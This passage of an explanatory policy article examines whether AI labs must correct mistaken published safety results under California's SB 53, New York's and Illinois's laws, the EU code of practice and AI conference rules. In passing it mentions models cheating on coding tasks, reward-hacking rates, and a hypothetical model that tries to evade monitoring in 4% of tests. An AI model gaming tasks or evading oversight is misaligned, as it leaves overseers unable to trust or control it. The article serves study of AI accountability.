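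Legislators added this exception while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from a large developer. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

Many of the errors labs have corrected would probably fall outside the ban. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an AI-run cyberattack. A wrong figure for how often a model cheats on coding tasks isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company uses it as evidence that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

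The ban is also unclear about companies that discover a mistake they made in good faith. A company that repeated the wrong number in a new document could no longer claim good faith. Leaving the old document online is harder to judge, because the law doesn't define when a company "makes" a statement.

SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing serious incidents if they report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or to a colleague with the authority to fix it. If leaving an honest mistake uncorrected isn't a breach, an employee who reports a mistake their company won't correct would be protected only if it poses such a danger or another whistleblower law applies.

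A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to avoid the subject altogether. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because they have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But they could make the summaries vaguer, and a claim like "the risk is low" is much harder to disprove than a percentage.

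### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same ban and the same exception for honest, reasonable mistakes. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same ban, exception and maximum penalties. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

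Both laws penalise a company for leaving false information uncorrected, but only in its registration, a statement that a large developer must file listing its offices, major owners and contacts. The developer can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information there, but neither law has a daily penalty for a wrong safety result.

The New York office that will administer the RAISE Act can write regulations and consider additional publication requirements. It could plausibly use that power to make developers correct their safety reports, which California's law does not require.

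Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

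The auditor's main duty is to judge whether the company substantially complied with the law's transparency rules and to describe any material deviations. The auditor doesn't have to rerun tests or recalculate scores, but could still uncover errors that outsiders can't see. An honest and reasonable mistake doesn't break the rules, so an auditor who found one wouldn't necessarily have to report it. The company also has no explicit duty to follow the auditor's recommendations.

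A smaller provision in Illinois may help more with routine errors. It requires the published risk summaries to be machine-readable so that people can verify claims about models more easily. If the summaries included the number of test questions and attempts, outsiders could automate the kind of arithmetic checks that psychologists use.

### The EU's duty to update

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by using other methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

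Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the model's systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. One example in the code is evidence that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

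Unlike the US laws, this rule applies whether or not the company acted in good faith. An honest coding error triggers the duty if it is serious enough.

The company has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", which the code doesn't define. The update must include a changelog with the date, a version number, and an explanation of how and why the report changed. The company must then get the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim report.

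To make an update, the company has to repeat its full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate. This could catch related mistakes, but the extra work also gives the company a reason to decide that an error wasn't serious enough to require an update.

The AI Office has better material for finding errors than most outside readers do. A Model Report must contain all the test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, an explanation of how the company scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The office can ask for more examples. Five would usually be enough to reveal a scoring script that marks every answer wrong, but they would probably miss one that fails on 1% of answers:

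chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The public may not see a correction even when the AI Office does. According to LexBlog, signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only "as necessary".

### Have regulators used these rules?

New York's and Illinois's laws aren't in force yet, and the European Commission's enforcement powers weren't due to begin until August 2, 2026. There doesn't appear to be a public case of the Commission acting over an error in a Model Report.

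In August 2026, California began a formal investigation of OpenAI over a safety incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation does not concern a failure to correct a report. The state served a subpoena the next month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

In November the California attorney general's office sued OpenAI. According to the office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

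These are allegations, and it is unclear whether the suit relies on SB 53, since states can also challenge deceptive claims and public nuisances under older laws. Even if it does, a case about knowingly misleading the public wouldn't establish what a company must do about an honest mistake.

### Companies' own promises

Under these laws, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking the voluntary promises in its own safety framework. For example, if a framework promised to correct wrong results within 30 days, California's Attorney General could enforce that promise.

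The laws don't make companies promise to correct published results. SB 53 lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover, including how the company updates the framework and responds to serious incidents, but corrections aren't among them. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. Asking companies to describe how they correct their reports would be a modest addition.

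Anthropic has committed to writing sabotage risk reports for more capable models, but this commitment doesn't require it to correct errors in earlier reports. The company has nonetheless corrected its system cards without a law requiring it. It fixed the reward-hacking rates for Claude Opus 4 almost four weeks before California enacted SB 53.

Labs that sign the EU code take on some firmer commitments. They have to keep a changelog for their safety framework and assess at least once a year whether they have followed it, recording any lapses and the reasons.

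### Rules for authors

The venues that publish AI papers differ mainly in whether readers can see that something has changed:

| Venue | How a correction can appear | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | A new version or a withdrawal | Earlier versions, and the reason if the authors give one |
| ICML | A replacement file, or a retraction | No standard erratum |
| NeurIPS | A correction or retraction by the authors | No standard erratum |
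| ICLR | Public comments can point out a problem | The comments, which aren't formal corrections |
| TMLR | A separate reproducibility study | The new study, which doesn't change the original paper |

arXiv provides the clearest record, but its advice that authors explain their changes is hard to enforce. ICML's usual route only replaces the file, and after a deadline authors need the volume editor's permission. The deadline limits how long authors can easily fix a mistake, rather than how long they can leave one uncorrected.

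NeurIPS's rules are less settled, as its board's uncertainty over the invented references showed. Publishing a reproducibility study in TMLR is too much work just to correct a wrong number in a table.

### One bug under each set of rules

Suppose a large lab reports in a system card that its new model tried to evade monitoring in 4% of tests. A month after release, an engineer finds that a bug made the scoring code miss half the cases, so the true rate is 8%. The lab had used the 4% figure to argue that the model was unlikely to escape human control and cause a catastrophe, so the error arguably concerns catastrophic risk. The lab had also taken reasonable care.

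In California, the lab could correct the card immediately, but it wouldn't clearly have to. It couldn't repeat the 4% figure, and it should account for the correct rate in the summaries of risk from internal use that it sends the state, normally every three months. Fixing the bug wouldn't require a new transparency report, because the model hasn't changed.

Under the EU code, whether the lab must update its Model Report depends on how it justified the release. If it had called the risk acceptable because the rate was below 5%, the correct figure would invalidate that argument and the lab would have to update the report. If its limit was 10%, the conclusion would still hold, but the safety margin would have fallen from six percentage points to two. The lab and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether that was a material change.

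The code also requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models every six months, but this might not get the error corrected. A company can skip an update if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed since the last report. Finding the bug didn't change how likely the model was to evade monitoring, so a literal reading would let the lab skip the update. Under the code, though, signatories should interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk.

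| Rules | Must the lab or authors correct the 4%? | By when? |
|---|---|---|
| California | No explicit duty, but repeating the figure could break the law | No deadline |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California, unless regulators add a duty | No deadline |
| Illinois, from 2027 | As in California, with yearly audits from 2028 | No deadline for the card |
| EU code, for signatories | Yes, if the error materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | A "reasonable" time, then five business days to give the AI Office the update |
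| The lab's own framework | Only if the lab promised to | Whatever date it promised |
| arXiv | No enforceable duty, but authors can post a new version | No deadline |
| ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR | No clear duty | No clear deadline |

Even in the EU case where the lab must act, it would owe the full correction to the AI Office. Unless the lab also changed the system card, the public could still read that the rate was 4%.
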